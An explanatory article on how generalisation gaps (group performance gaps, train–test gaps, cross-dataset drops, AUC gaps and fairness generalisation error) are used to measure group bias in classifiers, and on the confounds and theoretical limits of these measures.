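# The generalisation gap as a measure of group bias in classifiers: definitions, confounds and limits

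## What the gap is and what it is taken to show

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes, such as chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", or student records into "will drop out" and "will stay". Developers now usually build classifiers from examples rather than writing the rules by hand. They collect cases whose correct class, called the label, is already known, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs mostly match the labels. When there are two classes, the label for the one people are looking for is usually called positive and the other negative.

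People often call a classifier biased when it works less well for one demographic group (people who share an attribute such as sex, race or age) than for another. They also call it biased when it works less well on new data than on the data it learned from. Both claims rest on a difference between two performance figures, and "generalisation gap" has come to refer to several such differences. Whether a difference is evidence of bias depends a good deal on which figures were compared and what else could have caused it.

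### From examples to a performance figure

Suppose a hospital trains an X-ray classifier on its own patients. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the classifier's answer is $f(x)$. A loss is a number that measures how bad an answer is. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 when $f(x) = y$ and 1 otherwise. Its average over a set of images is the error rate. Accuracy, the share of images the classifier gets right, is one minus the error rate.

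Accuracy on the training data is a poor guide to future performance because a flexible program can simply memorise its training examples. So developers hold back some labelled examples as test data and measure accuracy there. They want to know how the program performs on the whole distribution, which is the source of the examples, described by how often each kind of image occurs with each label. They only have samples from that source, so they use test accuracy as an estimate. The estimate is reasonable as long as the test images come from the same distribution and played no part in training. A second hospital with different scanners and patients has a different distribution, so the first hospital's test accuracy may not hold there.

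### Three different gaps

Let $P$ be accuracy or any other performance measure where higher is better. For a group $g$, let $P_{\text{train}}(g)$ be performance on the group's training examples, $P_{\text{test}}(g)$ be performance on its test examples from the same dataset, and $P_{\text{new}}(g)$ be performance on its examples from a dataset collected elsewhere.

The group performance gap compares two groups in one measure, on the same test data and for the same classifier:

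$$G_{\text{test}} = P_{\text{test}}(A) - P_{\text{test}}(B).$$

The train–test gap compares training examples with unseen examples from the same distribution, and an analyst can compute it for each group separately:

$$T(g) = P_{\text{train}}(g) - P_{\text{test}}(g).$$

The cross-dataset drop compares the home test set with data that somebody collected elsewhere:

$$D(g) = P_{\text{test}}(g) - P_{\text{new}}(g).$$

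Papers calculate the gap between groups in different ways. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for models that read retinal images, uses the absolute difference between two groups' accuracies, which does not show which group has the lower accuracy. With more than two groups, analysts usually report the highest figure minus the lowest. *FAST-CAD* (2025), a paper on stroke diagnosis, does this with each group's average loss and distinguishes the gap in the sample from the gap in the population. Anyone who reports a group gap has measured it in a sample but is usually making a claim about the population.

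*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) uses the phrase in another sense. Its "fairness generalization gap" is the expected difference between a fairness measure's value in the population and its value on the training sample. If the measure is the difference between two groups, and the groups are level on the training data but seven points apart in the population, the fairness generalization gap is seven points.

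A group performance gap depends on the test set as well as the classifier. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) trained a classifier to guess people's occupations from short biographies. Keeping the training data and type of model the same, they tested it on the original test set and on versions with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. Gaps in the true positive rate (the share of actual nurses, say, whom the classifier recognises as nurses) barely changed. Gaps in precision (the share of people it labels as nurses who really are nurses) changed much more, with their sum over occupations rising from 1.87 on the original test set to 3.69 on a version balanced by discarding examples. The correlation between an occupation's precision gap and its share of women in the training data changed sign, from 0.71 to −0.89.

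### A worked example

Say the hospital's classifier produces the following accuracies for two groups of patients, and a second hospital then adopts it.

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Home test data | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| New site | 87% | 86% | 1 point |
| Train–test gap | 4 points | 11 points | |
| Cross-dataset drop | 8 points | 2 points | |

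The train–test gap and the cross-dataset drop disagree about which group the classifier serves worse. The train–test gap is 11 points for group B and 4 for group A, but the cross-dataset drop is 8 points for A and 2 for B. The group performance gap, with B behind, is large at the first hospital and almost zero at the second, so an auditor who visited only the second would probably report near-equal treatment.

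The numbers are consistent with one another, and simple arithmetic connects them:

$$G_{\text{test}} = G_{\text{train}} + T(B) - T(A) = 0 + 11 - 4 = 7,$$
$$G_{\text{new}} = G_{\text{test}} + D(B) - D(A) = 7 + 2 - 8 = 1.$$

The second line shows why the group gap nearly vanishes. Accuracy fell by eight points for group A between the first hospital and the second, but by only two points for group B, which still has the lowest accuracy at the second hospital. The measures give different answers about which group is worse served because each compares a group's accuracy with something different: the other group's accuracy, the group's own training result, or its own result at the first hospital. None of them measures how accurate the classifier is for a group, so a gap is hard to interpret without the accuracy figures used to calculate it.

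### Several meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" is at least as ambiguous as "gap". Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, complain that debates in this area suffer because people use the word in different ways, some purely descriptive and some pejorative. They use it neutrally to mean a deviation from a standard, and the kind of bias depends on the standard.

In statistics, the standard is the true value of some quantity. An estimator is a rule for guessing that quantity from a sample, and its bias is the average guess minus the true value, $E[\hat\theta] - \theta$. The US standards agency's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (NIST, 2022) contrasts bias in this sense with random error, which distorts a single result but balances out on average. If the hospital tested its classifier only on its sharpest images, it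 would overestimate the accuracy, and testing on ten times as many sharp images would not correct the error.

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the part of the world it is meant to represent. In *Improve Model Generalization and Robustness to Dataset Bias*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe a study of chest X-rays from different institutions. At one institution, more than 80% of the images were tagged as portable scans because the patients were too ill to move. Another institution's images all came from outpatients and had no such tag. Zhang and colleagues relate this to bias in the statistical sense, since a skewed dataset pushes the parameters a model learns away from their true values.

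Most people who accuse a classifier of bias mean group bias, a systematic disadvantage to a group that is due to the classifier or to how somebody built it. This standard is partly moral and can differ from the statistical one. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, use the example of universities that predict student success from past records. If racism at a university held some students back, an accurate model of those records will predict that similar students will do badly. The model is objectionable even though it fits the data. They add that the same model could be unbiased at one university and biased at another, because bias also depends on where and for what purpose people use the model.

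The senses are connected all the same. Stinson (2025), in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias*, sets out how bias of moral import can result from statistical bias. But one has to show the connection in each case. (Textbooks on machine learning have yet another use of the word, for error that arises because a model is too simple to represent the best predictor. "Poor fit" is a less confusing name for that.)

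### How each gap came to count as evidence

In research on language technology, the group performance gap is nearly the standard measure of bias. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) reviewed 146 papers on social bias and identified 26 metrics that measure differences in performance between groups. They expressed 22 of these, including the difference in accuracy, in a common form that computes a score for each group and then compares the scores, most often by subtraction.

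Some researchers treat the gap as a symptom of bias, and others treat it as the bias itself. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) includes performance gaps among metrics whose output is the "quantity of bias measured", so that "the further from 0 the number is, the larger the bias is". This usage makes the gap bias by definition, so no inference is needed. Other work infers bias from the gap with little argument. Orgad and Belinkov imagine a program that filters job applications and picks out valid male candidates more often than valid female ones, and they conclude that qualified women lose out because of bias. Fazelpour and Danks discuss a student-success model whose survey data missed part of the student body. They write that the model will probably under-perform for those students; "that is, the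 algorithm will likely be biased against them". The gap alone would not reveal how it arose, but Fazelpour and Danks at least describe a mechanism, the missing data, that would make it a product of how people built the model.

The train–test gap is less directly connected with bias. In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) trained a neural network to tell blond hair from other hair on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Blond men make up 1% of the training images. The network fitted those images but did badly on unseen blond men, with test accuracy levelling off at around 45%, while average accuracy showed no comparable gap. Nanfack and Belilovsky call this overfitting to the minority group, meaning that the network memorised its few blond men and learned little about blond men in general. They say that relying on misleading cues can hurt fairness, and they treat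 the group's train–test gap as a warning that earlier work had not stressed enough, but they do not say that the gap proves bias.

The cross-dataset drop was first used to check datasets. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros asked how well popular image collections represent the visual world. They could not compare a collection with the visual world directly, because any sample of that world would be another dataset and could also be biased. So they trained object recognisers on one collection and tested them on others. For recognising cars, the average score fell from 53.4% on the same collection to 27.5% on the others, and they took such drops as a sign of bias in the collections. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) turned the comparison into an index on which any value above 0.5 indicates the presence of a bias. The problem persists in larger, modern datasets.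 In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), models did best on a given collection only when they had trained on that same collection. These papers use the drop as evidence of dataset bias, and a further step is needed to infer a disadvantage for a particular group.

### AUC and the AUC gap

Researchers have proposed one version of the group performance gap as a common measure of bias. It is motivated by a weakness of accuracy as a performance measure. In *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023) predicted whether first-year students at four US universities would return for a second year. At one of the four, 98% do. A program that predicts "will return" for every student there is 98% accurate but useless for finding students who need help.

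Gardner and colleagues therefore used AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Most classifiers first produce a score, often a probability, and answer "positive" when the score passes a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it has a plainer reading, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. With $s$ for the score, and $X^+$ and $X^-$ for a random positive and a random negative case,

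$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\left[s(X^+) > s(X^-)\right].$$

To estimate AUC, one forms every pair of a positive and a negative case and calculates the share in which the positive has the higher score (*FairPOT*, 2025). A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one 0.5. For example, two positives with scores 0.9 and 0.4 and three negatives with scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 make six pairs. The positive scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the estimate is 5/6, or about 0.83.

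The AUC gap is the largest difference between the AUCs of any two groups:

$$\text{AUC gap} = \max_{g,g'} \left|\text{AUC}_g - \text{AUC}_{g'}\right|,$$

which is the same as the highest group AUC minus the lowest. Gardner and colleagues had a specific reason for choosing it. Many fairness measures assume that one answer is the favourable one, as with a loan. A dropout prediction helps a student only if it is correct, whichever way it goes, so the goal they set was equal predictive performance for all groups. They computed the gap over combinations of sex and minority status, and found disparities that an analysis of one attribute at a time had concealed.

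In *Towards a Consistent Measure of Model Bias*, Lee, Brooks and colleagues (2023) then recommended the AUC gap to teams building AI tools for mathematics teaching in low-income middle schools. They wanted a common benchmark, and the AUC gap is practical because it works with any algorithm that yields an AUC and with any number of groups. They present it as a way "to measure bias", but concede that it does not measure the source of any bias that might exist. This limitation matters because group bias is defined by where a disadvantage comes from.

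The measure has since become common in medicine. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, includes the difference in AUC as one of four criteria. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) uses it as a pass mark. No group's gap exceeded 0.05 in AUC or 0.10 in the false negative rate, and the developers concluded that the model needed no correction. The largest AUC gap was 0.030, between types of insurance. The overall AUC was 0.689, so the model's performance was middling and about the same for every group. That may well be fair, but a small gap is also compatible with poor performance for every group.

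Two properties of the AUC gap limit what it can show. First, each group's AUC compares members of that group only with one another. If a model added 0.2 to every score in group B, B's AUC would not change, but a common threshold would flag more of B's members, both correctly and incorrectly. For this reason, *FairPOT* uses a related measure, xAUC, that compares positives in one group with negatives in another. Second, the gap uses only the groups with the highest and lowest AUCs. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026), which uses the AUC gap as its main fairness metric, notes that the size of the gap does not indicate how the difference arose. Lowering one group's AUC from 0.85 to 0.80 while the other stays at 0.75 halves the gap without improving the AUC of either group. The audit therefore requires more than a smaller gap, to distinguish improvement for the worst-off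 group from deterioration for the best-off.

### The inference from gap to bias

*FOCUS* gives formulas for group gaps in accuracy and AUC and calls them "descriptive subgroup diagnostics" that readers should not take for causal estimates of fairness. The warning is apt because group bias is a disadvantage caused by the classifier or by how people built it. If a classifier scores higher for group A than for group B on the same test data, inferring bias from that gap requires an argument whose premises people seldom write down.

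1. The cases in the two groups are equally difficult. The best possible predictor, working from the same inputs, would do equally well on both.
2. The labels are equally good. They match the truth as often for B as for A, and they go wrong in the same ways.
3. The sampling is comparable. The test examples of each group represent that group equally well, and they came through the same process of collection.
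4. There are enough data. Chance in the choice of examples, or in the training run, would not plausibly produce a difference of this size.

It follows that the gap is due to the classifier or the way somebody built it, and so that it reflects group bias.

This is an argument by elimination. A performance figure depends on the classifier, the cases, the labels that count as correct, and luck. The premises hold all of these equal except the classifier, which leaves it as the only explanation for the gap. If a premise fails, the conclusion may still be true, but it no longer follows from the gap. A failed premise can also hide bias, since a biased classifier can show no gap if B's cases are easier than A's.

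Lecture slides from Princeton University are unusually explicit about assumptions of this sort. Before introducing definitions of fairness for a model that predicts reoffending, they list the assumptions that the recorded label captures actual reoffending equally well for both groups, and that each group has enough examples in the training data to learn from and in the test data to evaluate on. The assumption about training data plays a different part in this argument, because premise 4 is about luck and a shortage of training data for one group is not just luck. If B does worse because the developers gathered too few examples of B, the gap comes from how they built the classifier and counts as group bias under the definition above.

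The other two gaps need adjusted premises. Reading group B's larger train–test gap as bias requires the premises about difficulty, labels and sampling to hold for the training examples too. Reading a cross-dataset drop as dataset bias assumes that both datasets are meant to represent the same thing. Torralba and Efros state this assumption explicitly, describing all the collections they tested as attempts to represent a single domain, the visual world. The assumption is much less obvious for data from two hospitals with different patients.

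Finally, the argument assumes that the groups are owed equal performance. Lee and colleagues adopt this standard explicitly, writing that a model is fair when all subgroups have equal prediction performance. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone propose a more conditional standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, they hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for disadvantaged groups than for advantaged ones and could be improved without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged. The second condition leads back to premise 1. If even the best possible predictor would do worse on B's cases, no better use of the same inputs will close the gap, and anyone who wants to close it has to ask whether someone could have collected better inputs.

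## Gaps between training and test data within each group

A group's train–test gap $T(g)$ is easy to compute, since a developer needs only the training and test data and a record of who belongs to which group. The gap usually arises because the classifier memorises training examples. It is often largest for the smallest group, so people read it as a sign of bias.

### How a network memorises a small group

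The hair-colour task on CelebA is the standard illustration. Researchers divide its 162,770 training photographs into four groups by hair colour (blond or not) and sex. Blond men account for 1,387 photographs, or 0.9%. The largest group has 71,629, about 52 times as many.

Hair colour is both the label and part of each group's definition here. Accuracy on blond men is therefore the true positive rate for men, not their overall accuracy. A network that predicted "not blond" for every man would score 0% on blond men and 100% on all other men.

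Each training step computes the loss on a batch of images and slightly adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce that loss. In simplified terms, this process leads to memorisation.

1. Early in training, the largest reductions come from patterns that hold for many images. Light hair predicts "blond", of course. But so few men are blond that a male face also predicts "not blond", and the network comes to rely on both.
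2. For blond men the two patterns conflict. The network still gets many of them wrong, and their loss stays high while the loss on most other images falls towards zero.
3. Most of the remaining loss now comes from these unusual images, so further corrections mostly serve to fix them. With millions of parameters, the network can fix each image separately, using details that happen to identify that one photograph, such as a hat or a particular background.
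4. Training accuracy ends up near 100% for every group. An unseen blond man has a different background and no hat, so none of the individual fixes applies to him, and his male face tips the answer towards "not blond".

A little algebra shows what the gap then measures. Suppose the general patterns alone get a share $r$ of a group's cases right, and the network memorises a share $m$ of the rest. If memorising has no effect on new cases, then

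$$P_{\text{train}} = r + m(1-r), \qquad P_{\text{test}} = r, \qquad T = m(1-r).$$

When the network has memorised all its training data ($m = 1$), a group with $r = 0.95$ has a gap of 5 points and a group with $r = 0.45$ has a gap of 55. $T(g)$ is then the group's test error rate, and the difference between two groups' train–test gaps equals the group performance gap on the test data. For such a network, the train–test gap adds nothing to test accuracy for deciding which group is worse off. It does give a hint about the cause, because the network was able to fit the group's examples but did not learn from them what it needed for new ones.

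Nanfack and Belilovsky's network has a test accuracy of roughly 0.45 on blond men. They plot its training accuracy but give no number, so the gap of 55 points assumes a perfect fit to the training data and is not a figure they report.

They also looked for direct evidence of memorisation. They took 100 images of blond men and 100 from the other groups. For each image, they removed neurons (the network's computing units) until the network's answer flipped, choosing neurons whose removal left its answers for a batch of other images mostly unchanged. Images of blond men flipped after fewer removals, and removing their neurons reduced training accuracy on the worst-off group less than removing the neurons tied to other images. Both results suggest that the network classified individual blond men using a few dedicated neurons rather than a general rule. In about 75% of cases, removing the neurons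 tied to one blond man improved accuracy on unseen blond men in the test data, so the assumption above that memorising does no harm to new cases was too optimistic.

Their remedy, FairDropout, gives memorisation its own neurons. During training, some neurons in a layer are used for every image, and each image also gets its own random subset of the rest. At test time they switch off all the image-specific neurons. Test accuracy on blond men again levelled off near 45% with those neurons on, but settled around 80% with them off. Both figures come from the same trained network, so differences in training can't explain the improvement. The network had learned enough to recognise most blond men, but the memorised details were reducing its accuracy.

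The improvement is much smaller when the competing methods are well tuned. In a benchmark where researchers tuned settings such as the learning rate for every method, standard training reached 69.1% on blond men and FairDropout 75.6%, averaged over three runs. Resampling the training data to balance the classes reached 74.1%. On a set of chest X-rays, with groups defined by diagnosis, race and sex, FairDropout raised the accuracy of the worst-off group only from 68.6% to 70.6%. The two figures for standard training on CelebA, 45% and 69.1%, come from the same photographs and the same type of network, so a group's size does not determine how badly a model will do on its unseen members.

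### What a group's size guarantees

Statistical learning theory does provide a ceiling that depends on size. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, study ways to train a model so that the highest group error is as low as possible. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left|\hat e_i(h) - e_i(h)\right| \le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta) + d\,\log n_i}{n_i}}\right)$$

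for every classifier $h$ in the class that the training procedure can choose from, and for every group $i$. Here $\hat e_i(h)$ is the error rate on the group's training examples, $e_i(h)$ is the expected error rate on the group's whole distribution, and $n_i$ is the number of training examples from the group. The number $\delta$ is the chance of drawing a training set for which the guarantee fails. The flexibility of the class enters through $d$, its VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line, $d$ is 3. The $O$ means "at most some constant times", and the theorem does not specify the constant.

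As an example, take the sizes of the smallest and largest CelebA groups, with $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the unknown constant set to 1:

$$n_i = 1{,}387: \ \sqrt{\frac{3.0 + 10 \times 7.23}{1{,}387}} \approx 0.23, \qquad n_i = 71{,}629: \ \sqrt{\frac{3.0 + 10 \times 11.18}{71{,}629}} \approx 0.04.$$

The ceiling is about 23 points for the small group and 4 for the large one. Only the ratio, nearly six to one, means much, because the constant in the formula is arbitrary. Halving the ceiling takes rather more than four times as many examples.

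A ceiling is not a prediction, though. It has to hold for every possible distribution and for every classifier in the class, including classifiers that training would never produce, so the actual gap can lie anywhere below it. Two groups of equal size have the same ceiling even if the members of one are all alike and the members of the other are very varied. And for flexible models the ceiling is useless. With the constant at 1, it exceeds 100 points for a group of 1,387 once $d$ passes about 190, and large image networks are far more flexible than that. A small group is a reason to check for overfitting, but its size is no evidence that overfitting has occurred. (The actual gap also varies with the particular examples that end up in the training set.)

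The bound for each group ignores the other groups' data. Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *To Pool or Not To Pool*, show how a group can benefit from data about others. They measure flexibility with a Rademacher average, which assigns each training example a random plus or minus sign and measures how closely the losses of some model in the class can match the signs. A class that can match random signs closely is flexible enough to memorise many training examples. They count only the models that training might plausibly produce. A shared model must do tolerably well across all the groups, so the other groups' data rule out many models before the group's own data are considered. The remaining class is less able to memorise the group's examples.

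They illustrate this with synthetic data for three groups. The outcome is a weighted sum of two inputs plus noise, and the true weights differ by group.

| Examples in group | True weights | Rademacher average, all models | Rademacher average, plausible models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.047 | 0.046 |
| 3,000 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| 500 | (0.3, 0) | 0.183 | 0.135 |

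Pooling lowers the upper bound on the train–test gap by almost nothing for the largest group, by a good deal for the smallest, and by the most, 39%, for the middle group. But a shared model suits the middle group worst, and it is fitted mainly to people in the other groups. If each group counts in proportion to its size, the best shared weights are about (0.18, 0.23), so the weight on the first input has the wrong sign for the middle group.

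Whether pooling improves actual performance depends on how similar the groups are and how much data each has. In a second synthetic experiment, Cousins and colleagues used three fairly similar groups that made up 75%, 20% and 5% of the data. For the two smaller groups, pooled models almost always had lower test loss than models trained on each group separately. At the largest sample size, however, the smallest group had about 1,638 examples and its separate model did better. Pooling is less favourable in CelebA because the other groups' photographs make a male face a misleading cue.

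### Fairness that does not carry over to new data

Developers sometimes add a fairness penalty to the loss so that training also reduces a measured difference between groups. Because they measure this difference on the training data, a flexible model can overfit the penalty just as it can overfit labels.

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* sets out to quantify this. Its main example is demographic parity, the requirement that the classifier give positive answers at the same rate in both groups. Let $f(w, x_i)$ be the output, between 0 and 1, of a model with parameters $w$, and let $n_0$ and $n_1$ be the two groups' sizes in the sample $S$. The measured disparity is

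$$\ell_E(w, S) = \left|\frac{1}{n_0 + 2}\sum_{i \in \text{group } 0} f(w, x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_1 + 2}\sum_{i \in \text{group } 1} f(w, x_i)\right|.$$

This is the difference between the groups' average outputs, apart from the 2s, which prevent division by zero when a sample contains nobody from one group. The population value $\ell_P(w)$ is the average of the same quantity over fresh samples. The fairness generalisation error (the "fairness generalization gap" of the previous section) is then

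$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_P(W) - \ell_E(W, S)\right],$$

where the average runs over training sets and over the models $W$ that result from them. A positive value means that the model is, on average, less fair on new data than on its training data. Labels do not appear in the formula, so this version does not measure a gap in performance. A classifier could give both groups positive answers at the same rate and still be wrong more often about one of them. The paper therefore also covers equalised odds, which compares the groups separately among people whose true label is positive and people whose true label is negative.

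The experiment used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend within two years. The researchers trained neural networks in the ordinary way and with three fairness methods, using gender as the group attribute and varying the size of the training set. Each reported point averages 1,050 training runs. All four approaches produced a noticeable fairness generalisation error, especially when training data were scarce. Some fairness methods reduced this error slightly compared with ordinary training, while others increased it, in some cases doubling it.

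A fairness penalty can double the fairness generalisation error and still produce a fairer model. Suppose ordinary training gives a disparity of 0.10 on the training data and 0.12 on new data, while training with the penalty gives 0.01 and 0.05. The error doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, but the second model is much fairer on new data. A large error means that a model's disparity on the training data is a poor guide to its disparity in use. Deciding which model is fairer requires comparing their disparities on test data.

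The paper proves several upper bounds on the error. They combine two quantities. One is the mutual information between the training data and the model, which measures how much one could learn about the training data from the finished model. The other depends on the group sizes:

$$\frac{1}{n_0 + 2} + \frac{1}{n_1 + 2}.$$

This comes to 0.0040 for 1,000 people split evenly and 0.0109 for a split of 900 to 100. If the information term stays the same, the uneven split raises the bound by a factor of about 2.7. The version for equalised odds depends on the smallest combination of group and true label. If only 20 of the 100 people in the smaller group have a positive label, those 20 probably account for most of the bound, however large the whole dataset is.

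To test whether balance helps in practice, the researchers drew half of each training batch from each group. The table below gives the disparity by gender on COMPAS test data for two of the fairness methods.

| | 250 training examples | 2,500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 0.056 | 0.026 |
| DiffDP, balanced batches | 0.042 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101 | 0.098 |
| HSIC, balanced batches | 0.059 | 0.008 |

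For Prejudice Remover, a third method, balancing made little difference (0.136 against 0.126 with 2,500 examples). The improvements for DiffDP and HSIC are large, but they only weakly support the theory. Balanced batches add no new people to the smaller group, and the table shows disparity on test data, not the difference between training and test. The relative benefit is also greatest with the most training data, where overfitting should matter least. A simpler explanation is that balancing helps the penalty reduce disparity in training, and this reduction carries over to test data.

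Two papers from 2026 extend the theory. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, bound the true gap between two groups directly. Their framework applies to any measure that is a difference between two average losses, so it covers the gap in error rates as well as demographic parity. In the PAC-Bayesian approach, one chooses a probability distribution over classifiers before seeing the data and another afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$ measures how far the second has moved from the first. In the simplest version, which generalises earlier work by other researchers, the bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

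$$G_{\text{true}} \le G_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(4\sqrt{n_a}/\delta)}{2 n_a}} + \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(4\sqrt{n_b}/\delta)}{2 n_b}}.$$

Here both gaps are absolute differences, and $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the groups' sizes in the training sample. The bound has no unknown constant, so one can calculate what it guarantees. With $K = 5$, $\delta = 0.05$, groups of 1,000 and 100, and a measured gap of 2 points, the true gap is at most $2 + 8 + 24 = 34$ points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the group of 100. If the same 1,100 people were split evenly, the bound would be about 23 points.

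Bastian and colleagues also derive a tighter bound, and they point out that results of this kind can mislead. The formula applies to a classifier that picks one of its component classifiers at random for each case. For example, one component might always be wrong about group A and right about group B, while a second does the reverse. Each has the largest possible gap, but choosing between them with equal probability gives both groups an error rate of 50% and a gap of zero. A guarantee for the random mixture is therefore weak evidence about any single classifier that someone might deploy, so they develop separate bounds for deterministic classifiers. They also build a training procedure that minimises the bounds, so that the resulting model comes with a guarantee on both its error and its group gap.

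Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, distinguish limiting how much a model reveals about the sensitive attribute of the people in its training data from ensuring that a disparity measured on that data will be similar in the population. Achieving the first does not achieve the second, which requires a limit on how much the model depends on those people's sensitive attributes and other inputs taken together.

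The first goal also does not protect against ordinary overfitting. The bound by Zamani and colleagues on the train–test gap includes the uncertainty about the label that remains once the sensitive attribute is known, and this part does not shrink as the data grow. If positive and negative labels are equally common and unrelated to the attribute, the bound on the gap in error rates is about 59 percentage points for any number of training examples, even when the model reveals nothing about the attribute. Zamani and colleagues caution that a high bound does not show that a particular model overfits. Their analysis also covers a common practice that simpler theory ignores, in which developers check a model repeatedly during training and keep the version they like best. It adds up the information from each update, and the total also accounts for the choice of version.

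### Small gaps and poor service

All of these results concern the difference between a classifier's performance on training data and on new data. They don't show how well it works for anyone. The following example has three groups, and all its figures are invented except the 45%.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Train–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most members memorised | 100% | 45% | 55 points |
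| Never learned well | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Learned well | 100% | 95% | 5 points |

The group in the second row has no train–test gap, although one in five of its members gets a wrong answer. Anyone who ranked the groups by their gaps would conclude that it was better served than the group in the third row, whose test accuracy is 15 points higher. Rearranging the identity from the previous section shows why this happens:

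$$T(B) - T(A) = G_{\text{test}} - G_{\text{train}}.$$

Comparing two groups' train–test gaps measures how much the difference between the groups grew from training to test. Any disadvantage already in the training data cancels out, as it does in the fairness generalisation error. If a classifier gives a positive answer to 40% of group A and 20% of group B, both in the training data and in the population, its disparity is 20 percentage points but its fairness generalisation error is zero.

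Training methods that protect privacy produce this situation in practice. Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record changes the probabilities of the possible trained models only slightly. The usual way to achieve it limits the influence of each example on every correction and adds random noise. This makes memorising individuals difficult. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, prove that it also limits the difference between training and test behaviour. For any measure between 0 and 1, the expected difference is at most

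$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget and smaller values mean stricter privacy. (This is the simplest case, with no allowance for rare failures of the guarantee.) The ceiling is 5 points for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 46 points for $\varepsilon = 1$. They prove a related result for the accuracy of small groups, which holds on average over training sets.

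On CelebA, Kulynych and colleagues found a large train–test gap for blond men under standard training and a small one under private training. They also tried showing the network blond men more often. This had little effect under standard training, presumably because the network had already fitted those photographs. It did improve accuracy for the group under private training, where the network could not fit the photographs one by one. The train–test gap therefore helps a developer choose a remedy. If training accuracy for a group is nearly perfect, giving its examples more weight is unlikely to do much unless something also prevents memorisation.

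But a model trained privately can have a small gap and still perform worse for some groups. Kulynych and colleagues cite earlier work, also on CelebA, in which switching from standard to private training caused a significant drop in accuracy for faces with darker skin and a less severe drop for faces with lighter skin. An auditor who looked only at train–test gaps would see an improvement, even though accuracy had fallen for the darker-skinned group. The disparity also appears in accuracy on the training data, however, which makes it easier to detect and correct during development.

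### Overfitting as a measure of exposure

The train–test gap is more directly relevant to privacy. If a model behaves differently towards people in its training data than towards everyone else, it can reveal who was in the data. This can be harmful when, for example, the training data come from patients with a particular disease. A group with a larger gap may therefore face a greater privacy risk.

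Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, proposes to use this in audits. The proposed measure divides a group's rate of positive predictions $R(g)$ by its train–test gap:

$$\frac{R(g)}{\max\left(T(g),\, 0.001\right)}.$$

The numerator represents the group's benefit from the system, and the denominator represents its exposure, with a minimum value to avoid division by zero. The measure treats a system as equitable when the ratio is the same for both groups. The justification for the denominator is a theorem about one simple way of guessing who was in the training data. It shows that the gap is an upper limit on how much better than chance this method can do. More capable methods can exceed that limit. The rest of the proposal depends on the moral view that people who bear more risk without having chosen it should get more benefit in return. Naidu presents this view as one position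 among several.

The clearest example is a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether each person is a professor or a nurse. Without private training, the train–test gap was 2.9 points for men and 4.5 points for women. The classifier labelled 86% of the men and 33% of the women as professors. Women were therefore more exposed and less likely to receive the higher-status label. The ratio of the percentage labelled professor to the train–test gap was about 7.5 for women and 29.3 for men.

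The evidence from COMPAS is weaker. A positive prediction there is that someone will reoffend, so the numerator represents harm. Naidu concludes that African-American defendants are doubly disadvantaged, with more harmful predictions and more exposure. But the train–test gaps of the two groups are nearly equal. Without private training they are 0.99 points for African-American defendants and 0.74 for the others, and both vary by a point or more from run to run. At a privacy budget of 5 both are 0.65 points, and at 10 the gap for African-American defendants is slightly smaller. The ratios differ mostly because the predictions differ, and dividing by such small gaps magnifies the difference.

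Naidu also compared the measure with an empirical test of exposure, in 36 combinations of dataset, group attribute and privacy budget. The two agreed on which group had the higher ratio in 32 of the 36. All four disagreements came from US census data on income, where the measure had shown no robust difference between the groups.

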